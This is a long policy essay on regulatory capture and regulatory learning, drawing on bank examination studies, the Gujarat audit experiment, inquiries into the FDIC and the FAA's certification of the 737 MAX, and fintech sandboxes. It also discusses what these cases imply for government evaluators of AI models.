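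Gopalan and colleagues concluded, in a summary of an earlier version of their work, that the benefits of local supervision outweigh the conflicts of interest. That is a fair reading of the net effect on banks' risk-taking, but it leaves open whether local examiners were somewhat captured. An examiner who gives a familiar bank the benefit of the doubt may still restrain it more than a distant examiner who doesn't notice the problem.

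The regulator did not choose at random which offices to close, so these comparisons depend on how well the researchers matched the banks. An episode in the 1980s gives a cleaner test of losing examiners altogether. After a long political campaign, the office that supervised savings and loan associations, or thrifts (lenders that mostly made home loans), in several southern states moved from Arkansas to Dallas. According to Bank Director's *When All The Examiners Left*, 37 of the 48 people in its supervision department refused to move. Most of those who stayed were junior administrators, and two field agents were left to cover almost 500 thrifts. The office hired replacements, but slides by Kandrac and Schlusche, two Federal Reserve economists, show that 43% of the district's examiners were trainees in 1984, compared with 22% across the whole system.

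Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, found that the district's thrifts then made riskier loans, grew faster and relied more on low-quality capital, even though the rules had not changed. More of them failed, and the failures cost more, partly because officials took longer to close insolvent thrifts. In a 2018 version, Kandrac and Schlusche reported that similar institutions in the same area with a different supervisor showed none of these patterns, so the Texas economy is unlikely to explain them.

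In 1986, Washington sent in examiners and supervisors from other parts of the country who had no long-standing ties to the thrifts. Kandrac and Schlusche found that the extra risk-taking then stopped. This suggests that much of the earlier damage came from having too few competent examiners, and that outsiders can restrain firms if there are enough of them. A government may therefore be able to oversee firms without relying on examiners who are close to them.

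### What examiners learn on site

The office closures show that distance changes what banks do, but they don't show what a nearby examiner knows. Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in *Bank Supervision as Information Production*, using 25,245 examinations of American bank holding companies (the firms that own banks) between 2005 and 2023. Their model predicted each company's rating from its accounts, its previous rating and its share price if it had one. The model explained 70–80% of the variation in ratings, and they treated the rest as a mixture of private information and the examiner's judgement.

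If examiners learn things by visiting, their ratings should differ more from the model's prediction when they visit. On-site ratings were only 0.027 of a grade further from the prediction than ratings made at a distance, an increase of about 12% on the average difference. Ratings by examiners based more than 50 miles away were 0.033 of a grade closer to the prediction. The effect of visiting was concentrated among companies without publicly traded shares, about which outsiders have less information. The model already includes part of what examiners know, because it uses the previous rating, which is confidential and reflects what the last examiner found.

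But an examiner who has grown fond of a bank's managers will also depart from the prediction. Beyhaghi and colleagues measured how far ratings moved but did not test whether the move made them more accurate. In a discussion of the paper, Tomy (2026), an accounting researcher at the University of Chicago, described its subject as the extent, causes and effects of examiners' discretion, which is a more neutral description than "information production".

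The effects on banks give a little evidence about whether the examiners were right. After a rating one grade tougher than predicted, a company's assets fell by 5.9% and its capital ratios rose. A bank would probably react this way to a harsh rating even if the examiner was wrong, since the rating restricts what it can do. The lenient ratings are more informative. Bad loans at the banks that received them later rose by 0.1 percentage points, from an average of 1.3%. These banks should have done well if their examiners had mostly been acting on good news that the accounts didn't show, so either some of the leniency was a mistake, or it encouraged the banks to take more risk.

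Examiners also differed for reasons unrelated to access. Some were consistently tougher than others at every bank they rated. Average strictness also changed over time. Examiners were 0.28 of a grade more lenient than predicted during the global financial crisis and 0.08 stricter than predicted in 2014, and they became more lenient again before several banks failed in 2023. These shifts are an example of correlated error. A second examiner from the same agency in the same year would have been a poor check on the first, because the same shift would have affected both.

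American regulators are considering giving examiners less discretion. In May 2026 they proposed to tie CAMELS ratings more closely to a bank's finances, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Regulators Propose Reshaping Secret Bank Ratings Process* (2026). The management score would lose its special weight, and Starling Insights reports that examiners would generally have to show that a management problem was linked to the bank's financial condition before downgrading the bank for it. That would leave less room for favouritism and prejudice. But examiners talk to managers largely so that they can act on problems before these appear in the accounts, and the proposal would make that harder.

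### How long an examiner should stay

Rotating examiners is a common precaution against capture, but none of these studies tests it directly. Gujarat already barred audit firms from working for the same factory for more than three years in a row. False reports remained widespread because the factory also chose and paid the next auditor. The trial reassigned auditors each year, but as part of a larger package of changes.

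The American banks alternated between two agencies on a timetable, which the researchers used to compare the agencies. They also looked at what happened when alternation replaced an older arrangement in which state and federal examiners both oversaw the bank every year. Ratings became more lenient and banks held slightly less capital, probably because the tougher agency now came half as often. Alternation is therefore a weaker safeguard than having both examiners every year, though it costs less. The researchers did not compare examiners who had known a bank for one year with those who had known it for ten.

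Short assignments may have drawbacks. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than a year may work better where an auditor has to spend time learning a client's business, as in financial accounting. The Dallas episode shows the danger of losing experienced people all at once. These are reasons to stagger any rotation so that someone who knows the firm is always there, but the right length for an assignment remains a guess.

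### Applying this to AI

The Gujarat result applies most directly to private companies that test AI models for a fee. If the developer chooses the tester and can replace it next time, the tester has the same reason to be lenient as the auditors had. A government could require developers to pay into a common fund, assign testers at random and have someone else repeat a random share of the tests. Random assignment would achieve less than in Gujarat if only a few companies could test the most capable models.

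AISI and CAISI are publicly funded, so developers can't buy a favourable report from them in this way. But because developers grant them access voluntarily, a developer has some of the power that a Gujarat factory had over its auditor. In the trial, the same audit firms reported differently depending on how much power their clients had over them, which is a reason to take that power seriously even where nobody is corrupt.

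The evidence on distance also tends to support close contact with developers, although distance matters less for testing a model, which an evaluator can question from anywhere. Much like a bank examiner, an evaluator who stays away misses conversations with staff, internal records, and a sense of which problems worry the engineers. Visits added most at banks about which the public knew little, and the public also knows little about a developer's unreleased models. On-site work therefore seems likely to be especially useful for those models, although nobody has run the experiment.

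According to the finding about local economies, state examiners could be lenient simply because they cared about employment at home, without taking bribes or seeking jobs in the industry. A national evaluator has a similar reason to be lenient when it tests its own country's leading companies under a government that wants them to win. CAISI's duties include both testing American technology and defending it against foreign regulation. The banking evidence suggests that the pressure to be lenient would be strongest when the industry was in difficulty. An evaluator in another country would not share that loyalty, which is one argument for having evaluators from two countries examine the same model.

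Other parts of the banking evidence are harder to apply to AI. Banks respond to examiners in large part because examiners can order a bank to stop a practice or remove its managers, and AISI and CAISI have no such powers. In Gujarat, better information reduced pollution mainly where the regulator was willing to shut a factory down. An accurate report on an AI model may likewise change little unless a regulator, a customer or the developer's own management is willing to act on it.

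Examiners also score every bank on the same scale, and banks fail often enough for researchers to see whose scores were too generous. AI evaluators mostly have neither a common rating nor a record of failures to compare it with. If AISI and CAISI tested the same models and published scores on a shared scale, researchers could measure the gap between their scores, as Agarwal and colleagues did for bank examiners. They would still struggle to tell which scores were right, because the worst outcomes that evaluators worry about have not happened.

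A re-check of an AI test has a similar weakness. The engineers in Gujarat could take a reading from the same chimney that everyone accepted as the truth. Repeating a developer's test on the same model can show whether the developer reported it honestly, but it also repeats any flaw in the test.

Before these auditors and examiners started work, the law had also settled what they were looking for. Gujarat's factories had a limit of 150 milligrams of particles per cubic metre, and the CAMELS system lists what a bank examiner must assess. An examiner could apply these standards strictly or leniently but had little say in which harms counted. Officials who work with AI developers are still helping to decide which harms count, and the experiments provide almost no evidence about that part of a view of risk.

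## Investigations of regulators who relied on the firms they oversaw

The experiments measured changes in examiners' ratings, but not what the examiners knew or told each other. Official inquiries can find this out because investigators read internal emails and question staff, sometimes under a promise of anonymity. Inquiries into American banking and aviation have found firms that withheld information, officials who did not act on information they had, and officials who approved something they did not understand. These failures look similar from outside because the firm gets what it wants in each case.

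### Deference at the New York Fed

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervised several of the largest American banks before the 2008 crash. Afterwards its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had done so little about the risks. Beim and Christopher McCurdy, a member of the New York Fed's staff, interviewed people who worked in bank supervision there. Their *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) was internal and became public only when the commission that investigated the crisis for Congress released its papers.

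Beim and McCurdy concluded that supervisors had deferred too much to the banks, and so looked for problems less actively and followed them up less forcefully. One interviewee reported seeing capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. Some of the deference came from a belief that markets would correct themselves, which made supervisors reluctant to press their own views on a bank. Most bankers shared this judgement about how likely harm was, but so did many economists, so it is hard to tell whether the supervisors had picked it up from the banks.

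Staff also deferred to their own managers. Examiners' findings went through discussions meant to produce a consensus, and the wording often became milder. Staff learned not to stray far from their managers' views, and some stopped raising objections after managers had dismissed a few. An examiner could therefore report a problem at a bank without anyone pressing the bank to fix it, and getting more information from the banks would not have helped.

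Beim and McCurdy therefore recommended that the New York Fed hire independent-minded experts, get staff to speak up when they disagreed, and make critical questioning routine. Their interviews are good evidence that staff felt unable to speak up, but weaker evidence that doing so would have prevented the losses, since by 2009 everyone knew which worries had turned out to be right.

### Case managers at the FDIC

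Similar complaints came up 15 years later at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks. Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023, at an estimated cost of $3.2 billion to the insurance fund. *Bank Supervision* (2024), a review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports that supervisors had found numerous problems at the two banks as early as 2018. The supervisors took no enforcement action, which would have obliged the banks to fix the problems.

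GAO interviewed 109 examiners at the three federal bank regulators and became concerned about the FDIC's case managers. A case manager is a large bank's main contact at the FDIC, coordinates all communication with the bank and reviews the examiners' reports. The other two regulators move people in comparable jobs every five years, and the FDIC rotates its lead examiners, but a case manager could stay with the same bank indefinitely. Examiners on the teams overseeing two banks described biased behaviour by case managers, including informal meetings with the bank that may not have been appropriate. Some also said that case managers had changed or deleted findings without consulting them. One lead examiner learned that this had happened only on seeing the final report that the bank received.

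The FDIC objected that some of these findings seemed to rest on individual examiners' accounts, without documents or the other side's version. GAO could not give the FDIC the details because it had promised anonymity to the examiners, who feared retaliation. Its sample was also small and unrepresentative, and one complaint was that managers had added a violation to a report without evidence, which would have worked against the bank. GAO established that case managers could become too close to a bank and that some colleagues thought they had, but it did not show that long service had made any of them lenient.

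The FDIC also argued that case managers were a defence against capture, because they work in regional offices and check the examiners who spend time at the bank. GAO had treated them this way in its own 2020 review. By 2024 it had decided that case managers needed checking too, which raised Ayres and Braithwaite's worry that each layer of oversight would need another above it. GAO asked the FDIC to consider rotating case managers at its largest and most complex banks, and the head of GAO repeated the request in June 2026 in *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026). By then the FDIC required case managers to consult the examination team before changing its findings, but it had not agreed to rotation.

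Consultation can also weaken findings, as discussion did at the New York Fed. GAO addressed this risk by recommending that the FDIC record any dissenting views. A manager can still overrule an examiner, but an auditor can later see that the examiner objected.

The inaction before 2023 also has a possible explanation other than capture. Even an independent examiner may hesitate to punish a bank that hasn't broken a rule. The Federal Reserve, which supervised Silicon Valley Bank, had no enforceable standards for bank governance and risk management, and GAO thought this might have delayed tougher action. Examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the third regulator, had such a rule and found that it helped.

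### The FAA and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which decides whether new American aircraft are safe to fly, has long used manufacturers' engineers to check designs on its behalf. It used to appoint these engineers individually, and they reported to FAA staff. Under a newer system, Organization Designation Authorization, it authorises a company to manage a unit of its own employees who do this work. At Boeing, these employees represent the FAA, but Boeing pays their salaries. They know the aircraft far better than an outsider could, and the FAA has too few engineers to check everything itself.

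The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without the pilot's command. It relied on a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered MCAS repeatedly on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019. The pilots could not recover, and the crashes killed 346 people.

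Investigators found that Boeing had played down MCAS from early on. In June 2013, its employees planned to describe the software as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed to this plan, and there is no evidence that this employee told the FAA. Boeing also knew that in 2012 a test pilot in a simulator had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation, and had found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four of the FAA's representatives at Boeing knew about this test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

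In 2016 another representative raised concerns inside Boeing, but not with the FAA, about repeated activation and bad sensor data, which later contributed to both crashes. Not all of this silence broke the rules, since Boeing had no duty to share the simulator result. The representatives' position may partly explain the silence. In a Boeing survey that year, 39% of respondents perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

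Some FAA offices knew about changes to MCAS that others did not. In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the aircraft's tail at low speed. Within hours it asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The FAA's flight-test staff knew that the software now operated over a wider range, according to Insurance Journal (2020), but Boeing had not pointed out the change to the FAA's certification engineers. Several of those engineers told the transport department's inspector general that they did not have complete information about MCAS until January 2019, more than two months after the first crash, according to The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS*. The House committee concluded that Boeing's own chief project engineer had approved MCAS without fully understanding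 it.

During the approval process, the FAA gradually handed all of the checks to Boeing. Boeing had described MCAS in modest terms, and a system classed as critical to safety would have attracted more scrutiny. The FAA was therefore relying partly on Boeing's account of MCAS to decide how carefully to examine it. Kwon and Casper found the same circular problem in AI law.

The House committee blamed regulatory capture. Its best evidence is that FAA managers overruled their own technical experts several times and sided with Boeing, including over lightning protection on a different aircraft, the 787. In a draft internal survey, 49% of the FAA employees who responded did not expect the agency to address safety concerns. The approval of MCAS is weaker evidence, because even an official who disliked Boeing could have approved it based on the information Boeing supplied.

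Democratic staff wrote the House report, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The Department of Transportation's inspector general reached a milder verdict, finding that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that the process worked poorly for new technology in an old design and did not make Boeing's delegated staff independent enough.

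Even after the crashes, as the FAA tested whether the aircraft could return to service, Boeing improperly influenced simulator tests of how quickly pilots react when MCAS fails, according to a Senate Commerce Committee investigation.

Congress tightened the system in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information, and the FAA approves the people who join the delegated units. The FAA must also check a company's assumptions about how pilots will behave before delegating decisions on critical features. The law allows larger fines for putting pressure on delegated staff, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. Larger fines might deter companies more than the $1.21 million Boeing paid to settle two earlier cases.

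The FAA had also stopped letting Boeing sign the final safety certificate for each new MAX. In September 2025 it gave some of this work back, with Boeing and the FAA signing in alternate weeks. This resembles the alternating bank examiners and would let someone compare how strict Boeing and the FAA are. The inspector general still lists two of its 14 recommendations as open, including one on the rule for adding new technology to existing models, which was central to the MCAS problem.

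### Judging engineers instead of aircraft

Nearly a decade before the crashes, the sociologist John Downer argued in *Trust and Technology* (2010) that the FAA delegates so much because nobody can judge a complex aircraft from test results alone. Someone has to decide whether the tests were enough like real flight and whether an odd result matters, and engineers learn to make such decisions by working on the design. A regulator can't get all of this knowledge from documents, so it hands the technical questions to people who have the knowledge and concentrates on whether those people deserve its trust. If Downer is right, a bigger budget would reduce delegation but could not end it, and delegation is not in itself a sign of capture.

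Hardwig's layperson does much the same in trusting the cancer researcher. But a regulator who judges engineers also needs to know who decides their promotions and what happens to those who object. Boeing's survey of its FAA representatives provided this kind of evidence, and the House committee got the survey from a whistleblower.

Downer's argument explains why the FAA relied on Boeing better than it explains why the FAA missed the flaw. Engineers don't need years at Boeing to see the danger in letting software push an aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor. A Boeing employee representing the FAA raised the question in 2015, and many outside safety experts criticised the design once they knew about it. The FAA's engineers could probably have seen the problem if someone had given them a full and current description of the software.

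Government evaluators of AI are somewhat better placed than Downer's regulator, because they can question a model themselves. They are closer to the FAA's position when they ask how well a developer guards its internal models or whether it trained a model to do well on tests. There they are mostly judging the developer's staff, so the conditions those staff work under are part of the evidence.

### What inquiries miss

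Investigators looked at these agencies because banks had failed or aircraft had crashed. Nobody opens an inquiry when an engineer with delegated authority catches a flaw. The Department of Transportation OIG noted the FAA's historically excellent safety record, and the agency was delegating for much of that time. These cases therefore show how a close relationship can fail, but we can't infer from them how often it does.

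Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. An investigator who knows the cause of a crash can search the files for the person who predicted it and overlook the wrong predictions from the same month. Boeing's 39% would also be more informative if it could be compared with the same survey at a manufacturer whose aircraft had not crashed.

The OCC fared better in GAO's review. It places some of its teams inside the large banks they supervise, yet GAO found that it generally followed its procedures for turning concerns into enforcement, which include making decisions jointly and recording disagreements. This is modest evidence that an agency can work closely with firms and still act on its concerns, though GAO did not test whether the OCC's judgements of the banks were right.

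### Matching the remedy to the failure

An agency that misdiagnoses its problem may adopt a reform that does nothing for it.

| Failure | Example | What would help | What would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm withholds information | Boeing's simulator test | A duty to disclose, penalties, and protection for staff who report problems | Rotating the regulator's staff |
| Officials have the information but don't act | The problems found at the two banks from 2018 | Deadlines, recorded dissent, enforceable rules and perhaps rotation | More access to the firm |
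| Officials don't understand what they approve | The FAA's certification of MCAS | In-house experts, and one team responsible for the whole system | More documents that nobody puts together |

A single case can involve more than one of these. The FAA's engineers misunderstood MCAS partly because Boeing withheld information and partly because the agency's own offices did not share what they had.

The MCAS redesign shows why AI developers need to keep disclosing changes after the first test. A developer could change a model or its safeguards after a government evaluator has finished, so the evaluator needs to know whether the company released the version it tested. Relying on insiders to report such changes is also risky. Several of Boeing's representatives did not tell the FAA what they knew, even though they had a formal duty to it. A hotline for a developer's employees would probably get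 little use unless the law also protected their jobs.

Officials who already have the information need a requirement to act on it or explain why not. Since August 2023, FDIC examiners have had to consider stronger action if a bank has not fixed a problem by the next examination, and to explain in writing if they decide against it. AISI and CAISI could similarly record each weakness they report, whether the developer fixed it before release, and who decided to drop the matter. Rotating staff might also help, although the measured effects are uncertain.

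Lack of understanding is the hardest of these failures to fix in AI. Boeing's engineers could have explained MCAS to the FAA, but AI developers often don't fully understand their own models. A regulator with legal powers can still restrict a product until someone understands it. The FAA did this when it grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash, though China, the European Union and Canada had acted first. A government evaluator that did not understand an AI model well enough could only advise ministers and the developer to wait.

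## What regulators learned from sandboxes

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX only after two had crashed. In a sandbox, the regulator tries to learn about a product earlier, while only a small number of real customers are using it. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices how financial firms treat their customers, opened the first sandbox in 2016. By 2020 there were 73 sandboxes for fintech (new financial technology) in 57 countries, according to the World Bank's *Global Experiences from Regulatory Sandboxes* (2020).

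Part of the appeal of sandboxes is regulatory learning, meaning a change in a regulator's knowledge, rules or practice that comes from contact with firms. But most of the published evidence is about whether sandboxes helped the firms.

### How the British sandbox works

The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) lists five criteria that an applicant must meet. The firm must carry out or support financial business in the UK, and its product must be genuinely new and offer consumers an identifiable benefit. The firm must also need the sandbox to test the product and be ready to start. A successful applicant gets a case officer, who helps it design the test and brings in specialists from elsewhere in the FCA.

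The firm and the FCA then settle the legal position. Most start-ups need a licence, so the FCA usually grants a restricted authorisation, which limits the firm's business to the scale set out in its test plan. The FCA can also waive some of its own rules, give formal guidance, or write a letter saying it will not take enforcement action. It often gives an "informal steer", an early opinion on how the rules apply, which the firm relies on at its own risk.

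Before the test begins, they also agree on safeguards. Every firm needs an exit plan so that it can close the test at any point with little harm to customers. Other safeguards depend on the product. Firms that sent money abroad using digital currencies often had to guarantee refunds if the money was lost. One firm promised to sell people's homes within 90 days or lend them 95% of the value without interest, and the FCA made it hold extra capital in case the homes didn't sell. When software gave financial advice, a qualified adviser usually checked the output. In one such test, customers received their report immediately, but the firm told them not to act on it until a second message confirmed that the advice was suitable.

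The firm then runs the test, originally within six months, and reports to the FCA as it goes. At the end it writes a final report on what it found and what it will do next. If the test went well, the firm can seek permission to sell the product without the restrictions.

The FCA's *The Impact and Effectiveness of Innovate* (2019) gives the example of Laka, a bicycle insurer that charged customers at the end of each month based on their combined claims. The FCA advised Laka on which activities needed a licence. Laka capped the monthly charge so that customers knew the most they could owe, and it obtained full authorisation after the test.

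### What the FCA measured

The FCA received 146 applications in the sandbox's first year and accepted 50. By October 2017, 41 of those firms had tested their products or were doing so. The FCA judged the early signs encouraging in 2017 and again in 2019.

| Result | Figure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken to decide on authorisation (2019) | About 40% shorter than usual | Small samples, and the figure leaves out weeks of help before the application |
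| Successful testers still operating (2019) | About 80% | The FCA had picked firms that were ready to trade |
| First group still active after about two years (2019) | 76%, against 57% of rejected applicants | The rejected firms were probably weaker to begin with |
| First-group testers that raised investment during or after the test (2017) | At least 40% | Investors might have backed them anyway |

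The faster authorisations may simply reflect how much attention the firms received. A separate FCA scheme for new asset managers cut the average decision time from 199 days to 102, and the FCA acknowledged that this took substantial work by its staff and the firms. A restricted authorisation also gives the regulator less to approve than a full one. But the FCA pointed out that sandbox firms tended to have more complicated business models than ordinary applicants, which should have slowed decisions down.

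The rejected applicants are the closest thing to a comparison group, but the FCA turns away firms that are unready or offer nothing new, and such firms are more likely to fail whatever the regulator does. The first group also contained only 24 firms, so the margin of error on the 76% is about 17 percentage points. A lottery among equally promising applicants would have given a much better comparison, as random assignment did for the auditors in Gujarat. The FCA accepted that it could not show its support had caused the firms' success.

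A perfect comparison would still have measured benefits to firms, which the FCA reasonably wanted to know about because it has a legal duty to promote competition. In 2019 it examined whether firms gained certainty about the rules, whether established companies responded with better products, and whether the wider regulatory climate encouraged innovation. It did not examine whether its own staff had become better at judging risk. It could have tested this by asking case officers to predict what would go wrong with each product, then comparing their predictions with later complaints and losses.

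The FCA learned from its sandbox that banks were refusing accounts to whole categories of participating firms, especially those using distributed ledgers, the shared databases behind cryptocurrencies. It also found that start-ups could rarely meet the requirements for becoming an insurer, even for a small trial, and that volatile prices and a shortage of exchanges held back digital-currency payments. Its work with firms using distributed ledgers informed its later guidance on cryptoassets.

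Most of these lessons are about obstacles the firms faced, which case officers would have noticed because they spent their time helping firms past them. FCA supervisors looked for something different when they reviewed automated advice from two firms that the FCA's advice unit had supported. They were mostly positive, but found that the firms needed to disclose costs better and explain their recommendations more clearly.

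### Whether regulators changed their rules

In 2019 the World Bank and CGAP, an organisation that promotes financial services for poor people, surveyed financial regulators. Half of the 28 regulators that had replied when CGAP published *Do Regulatory Sandboxes Impact Financial Inclusion?* said they had changed rules in relation to sandbox tests and similar initiatives. CGAP also looked at public information on nearly 100 firms in 12 sandboxes and saw little evidence that sandboxes had led to formal changes in regulation.

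Both findings could be right. CGAP suggested that regulators might be reinterpreting existing rules, or that formal changes take longer to appear. A regulator that decides a video call counts as an identity check has changed its practice without rewriting the rule, so an outsider looking for new regulations would miss the change.

The question was also broad, since it covered all "innovation facilitators", which include advice desks, known as innovation hubs, as well as sandboxes. In the final results of CGAP and World Bank's *Regulatory Sandbox Global Survey (2019)*, 11 regulators reported changes "as a consequence" of their facilitators and 13 reported none. The hubs in the survey had accepted 1,390 firms and the sandboxes only 200, so some of the 11 may have been thinking of a hub. Only half of the 62 regulators approached had replied, and those with results to show were perhaps more likely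 to reply.

The World Bank's interviews support this. Some officials attributed rule changes to talking openly with firms and giving them guidance, neither of which requires a live test. If so, a hub could provide much of the learning for less money. Regulators estimated that a sandbox costs between $25,000 and $1 million. The FCA had nearly 100 staff working on fintech, though not all of them worked on the sandbox.

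The link between tests and rules is clearest where the regulator began with its own question. Malaysia's central bank wanted to know whether customers could prove their identity online instead of in person. Two fintech firms and seven banks tested ways to do this, and in December 2019 the central bank published draft requirements. When several firms work on the same problem, officials can also see which difficulties are specific to one product. The FCA has started to do more of this, with a group of firms testing stablecoins (digital tokens meant to hold a steady value) ahead of new rules on cryptoassets.

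Dubai's financial regulator studied how Sarwa, an online investment adviser, worked during its trial and then developed regulation that would allow its products onto the market. This was quick, but rules developed around one company may suit that company better than its rivals or customers. A new rule also doesn't show whether officials learned something true or adopted the company's point of view.

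Australia's first sandbox could teach its regulator little about fintech, because only one start-up used it in seven months. From December 2016, an eligible firm could start without approval once it had notified the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC). The World Bank attributes the low uptake to the scheme's narrow limits. ASIC did learn that those limits were too tight, and the government later doubled the length of the exemption to 24 months, admitted more kinds of product and gave ASIC more control over when an exemption began and ended.

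Morocco's central bank considered a sandbox and decided against it. It had worked out where the law was blocking fintech firms by reading their applications, without testing any products. Most of the firms could already operate under existing rules. The others needed a change in the banking law, so a firm might pass its test and then wait years for the legislature to act. The bank also thought it should regulate firms evenly and not make individual arrangements. It set up a single contact point for fintech firms and an innovation lab instead.

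A live test is most useful for questions about how people behave, such as whether customers understand a new kind of insurance, and much less useful for questions about what the law says.

### Between the firm and its case officer

Fahy (2022), in *Regulator reputation and the successful governance of innovation*, interviewed senior managers at 21 fintech firms, 15 of which had taken part in the British sandbox. More than half of the 21 said that the tests were more about establishing that the firms could sell the product legally than about whether the technology worked.

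Much of that work happened before the test. According to the managers, the FCA rarely gave a definite answer. The firm proposed a reading of the rules and explained its technology, and the officer indicated whether the firm could go ahead. One manager described writing the test plan, the test cases and the list of risks for a product with no precedent. In such cases the firm was helping to decide what compliance would mean for its own product. Information capture could begin this way, because an officer who starts from the firm's list of risks may not think of risks the firm left out.

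Regulators also influenced firms. Several firms simplified their products once they understood which rules would apply, and one persuaded its partner, an insurer, to change a policy that customers might have exploited. Only a minority said they had seriously negotiated over rules, and one complained that its arguments "don't matter" to the FCA. Another said it had convinced the FCA that established practices could safely change while the regulations stayed the same. CGAP's researchers could easily have missed informal changes like this.

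Some firms also learned to describe their products in terms familiar to financial professionals. They had at first stressed how new and exciting the products were, which worried regulators and investors. The change may have made the risks easier to understand, or it may only have made the products sound safer.

The firms became more forthcoming. Eleven of the 15 described a collaborative partnership with their officer, and ten of those were more willing to cooperate with the FCA afterwards. One manager said he would now raise a problem before it grew. A manager outside the sandbox feared that anything said to a regulator would go on record and later count against the firm. Fahy developed this part of the research in *Fostering regulator-innovator collaboration at the frontline* (2022).

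Two sandbox firms had a worse experience because their case officers kept changing and they had to explain themselves repeatedly. They came out no more willing to cooperate than before, or less willing. The studies of auditors and bank examiners did not measure this drawback of rotating staff.

Fahy found no sign that close contact made firms more willing to obey the rules. Most said they had always been willing, but firms would be expected to tell a researcher that. The 15 firms were volunteers, made up about a tenth of all participants, and gave only their own account. Fahy's results did not suggest harmful capture, but a firm that had won over its case officer might not have noticed, and would have had little reason to mention it.

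Fahy also called these trials "pseudo-experiments" and warned that regulators could mistake them for proper experiments. The FCA has referred to sandbox tests in its policy papers, although one firm's customers may be nothing like those in the wider market. In one test, a firm used a digital currency to send money from Britain to South Africa. The FCA reported that the firm's best rates were 5% to 50% cheaper than the best alternative, a figure that came from the firm's own comparison.

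Other trials were more rigorous. HSBC and a start-up called Pariti worked with the FCA's behavioural economists to test an app that helped people save. Its users saved about 20% more than similar customers who weren't in the trial. That is good evidence of a short-term benefit, but rare or slow-moving harms would have been much harder to detect.

### The riskwashing charge

*Governing Fintech and Fintech as Governance* (Brown and Piroska, 2021) argues that the FCA's sandbox makes fintech look safer than anyone has shown it to be. The paper calls this riskwashing, by analogy with greenwashing. A regulator riskwashes when its work makes a product seem less risky but is only a superficial or narrow imitation of a real attempt to assess and reduce the risk.

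One of their reasons is that a small trial with selected customers can't show what a product would do to the financial system or to society once it was in wide use. Even for harm to individuals, small numbers are a serious limitation. Suppose that n customers try a product and none is harmed. The highest rate of harm, p, that is still consistent with this result at the usual 95% level satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

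A trial in which none of 1,000 customers is harmed is therefore compatible with a product that harms 0.3% of its customers, which would be 3,000 people if a million bought it. This assumes that the trial customers are typical and that any harm would show up before the trial ended.

Brown and Piroska also objected that the firm and the regulator talk in private, which makes it easy for them to shape what everyone else hears about the risks. Their most serious objection is about independence, because the FCA's staff help develop the product and its safeguards and then have to judge the result. An officer who has spent months improving a safeguard may be slow to conclude that it doesn't work.

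The paper has limited evidence of how officers behaved, because the sandbox team declined to answer detailed questions. It relies instead on the FCA's published statements and on secondary material from journalists and advisory firms. These sources can show that an arrangement creates a conflict of interest, but not whether anyone gave in to it.

They also made the sandbox sound more permissive than it was by writing that the FCA exempted firms from requirements such as holding a licence. In fact, most start-ups needed a restricted licence and had to meet the FCA's basic conditions for one, applied in proportion to the size of the test. Most of Fahy's interviewees suggested that the process was quite demanding. On this evidence, the assessments were narrow, as Brown and Piroska said, but probably not superficial.

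The FCA's high rejection rate shows that it is selective, but not that it is strict about danger. In 2025 it accepted only 13% of applications to the sandbox, according to its *Innovation Insights*. The reasons it gives for turning firms away are mostly that the product is no longer new, that its benefit to consumers is unclear or that the test plan is poor. The one firm in the 2017 report that used its exit plan did so because too few customers wanted the product. Better evidence of strictness would be a list of products that the FCA had helped to develop and then refused to authorise.

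The evidence is firmer that outsiders treat entry to the sandbox as a kind of approval. Several of Fahy's interviewees said that acceptance had made them credible to banks and investors before they had tested anything. One manager took a hesitant insurer to see the FCA, which by his account told the insurer, "you have got to do it now". The FCA wrote in 2019 that it did not intervene in partnerships between firms. The manager's memory may be inexact, but the FCA had counted reassuring investors among the sandbox's successes.

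Reassurance is justified when a bank wrongly believes that a product is illegal, because correcting the mistake helps everyone. But a bank could easily take "this is legal" to mean "this is safe", and the FCA had not established that a product only starting its trial was safe.

Fahy concluded that the interviews could neither confirm nor refute the riskwashing charge, which seems right. Researchers could test the charge by comparing complaints and losses at sandbox firms with those at similar firms that never took part. In the meantime, a regulator could reduce the conflict of interest by having staff who have not worked with a firm decide whether to lift its restrictions.

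### Who tested Upstart's lending model?

Upstart, an American company, uses machine learning to decide who should get a loan. Besides the usual financial information, its model considers an applicant's education and employment history. This could help people with short credit records, but it could also disadvantage some racial groups, because education and employment differ between them. American law forbids discrimination in lending.

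The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) reviewed Upstart's model and gave the company a no-action letter, which offers some assurance that the regulator won't take enforcement action over a particular practice. The World Bank presents the case as a success for sandboxes. It reports that the model approved 27% more borrowers than a traditional model would have, at interest rates 16% lower, and concludes that the tests allayed the regulator's concern about bias.

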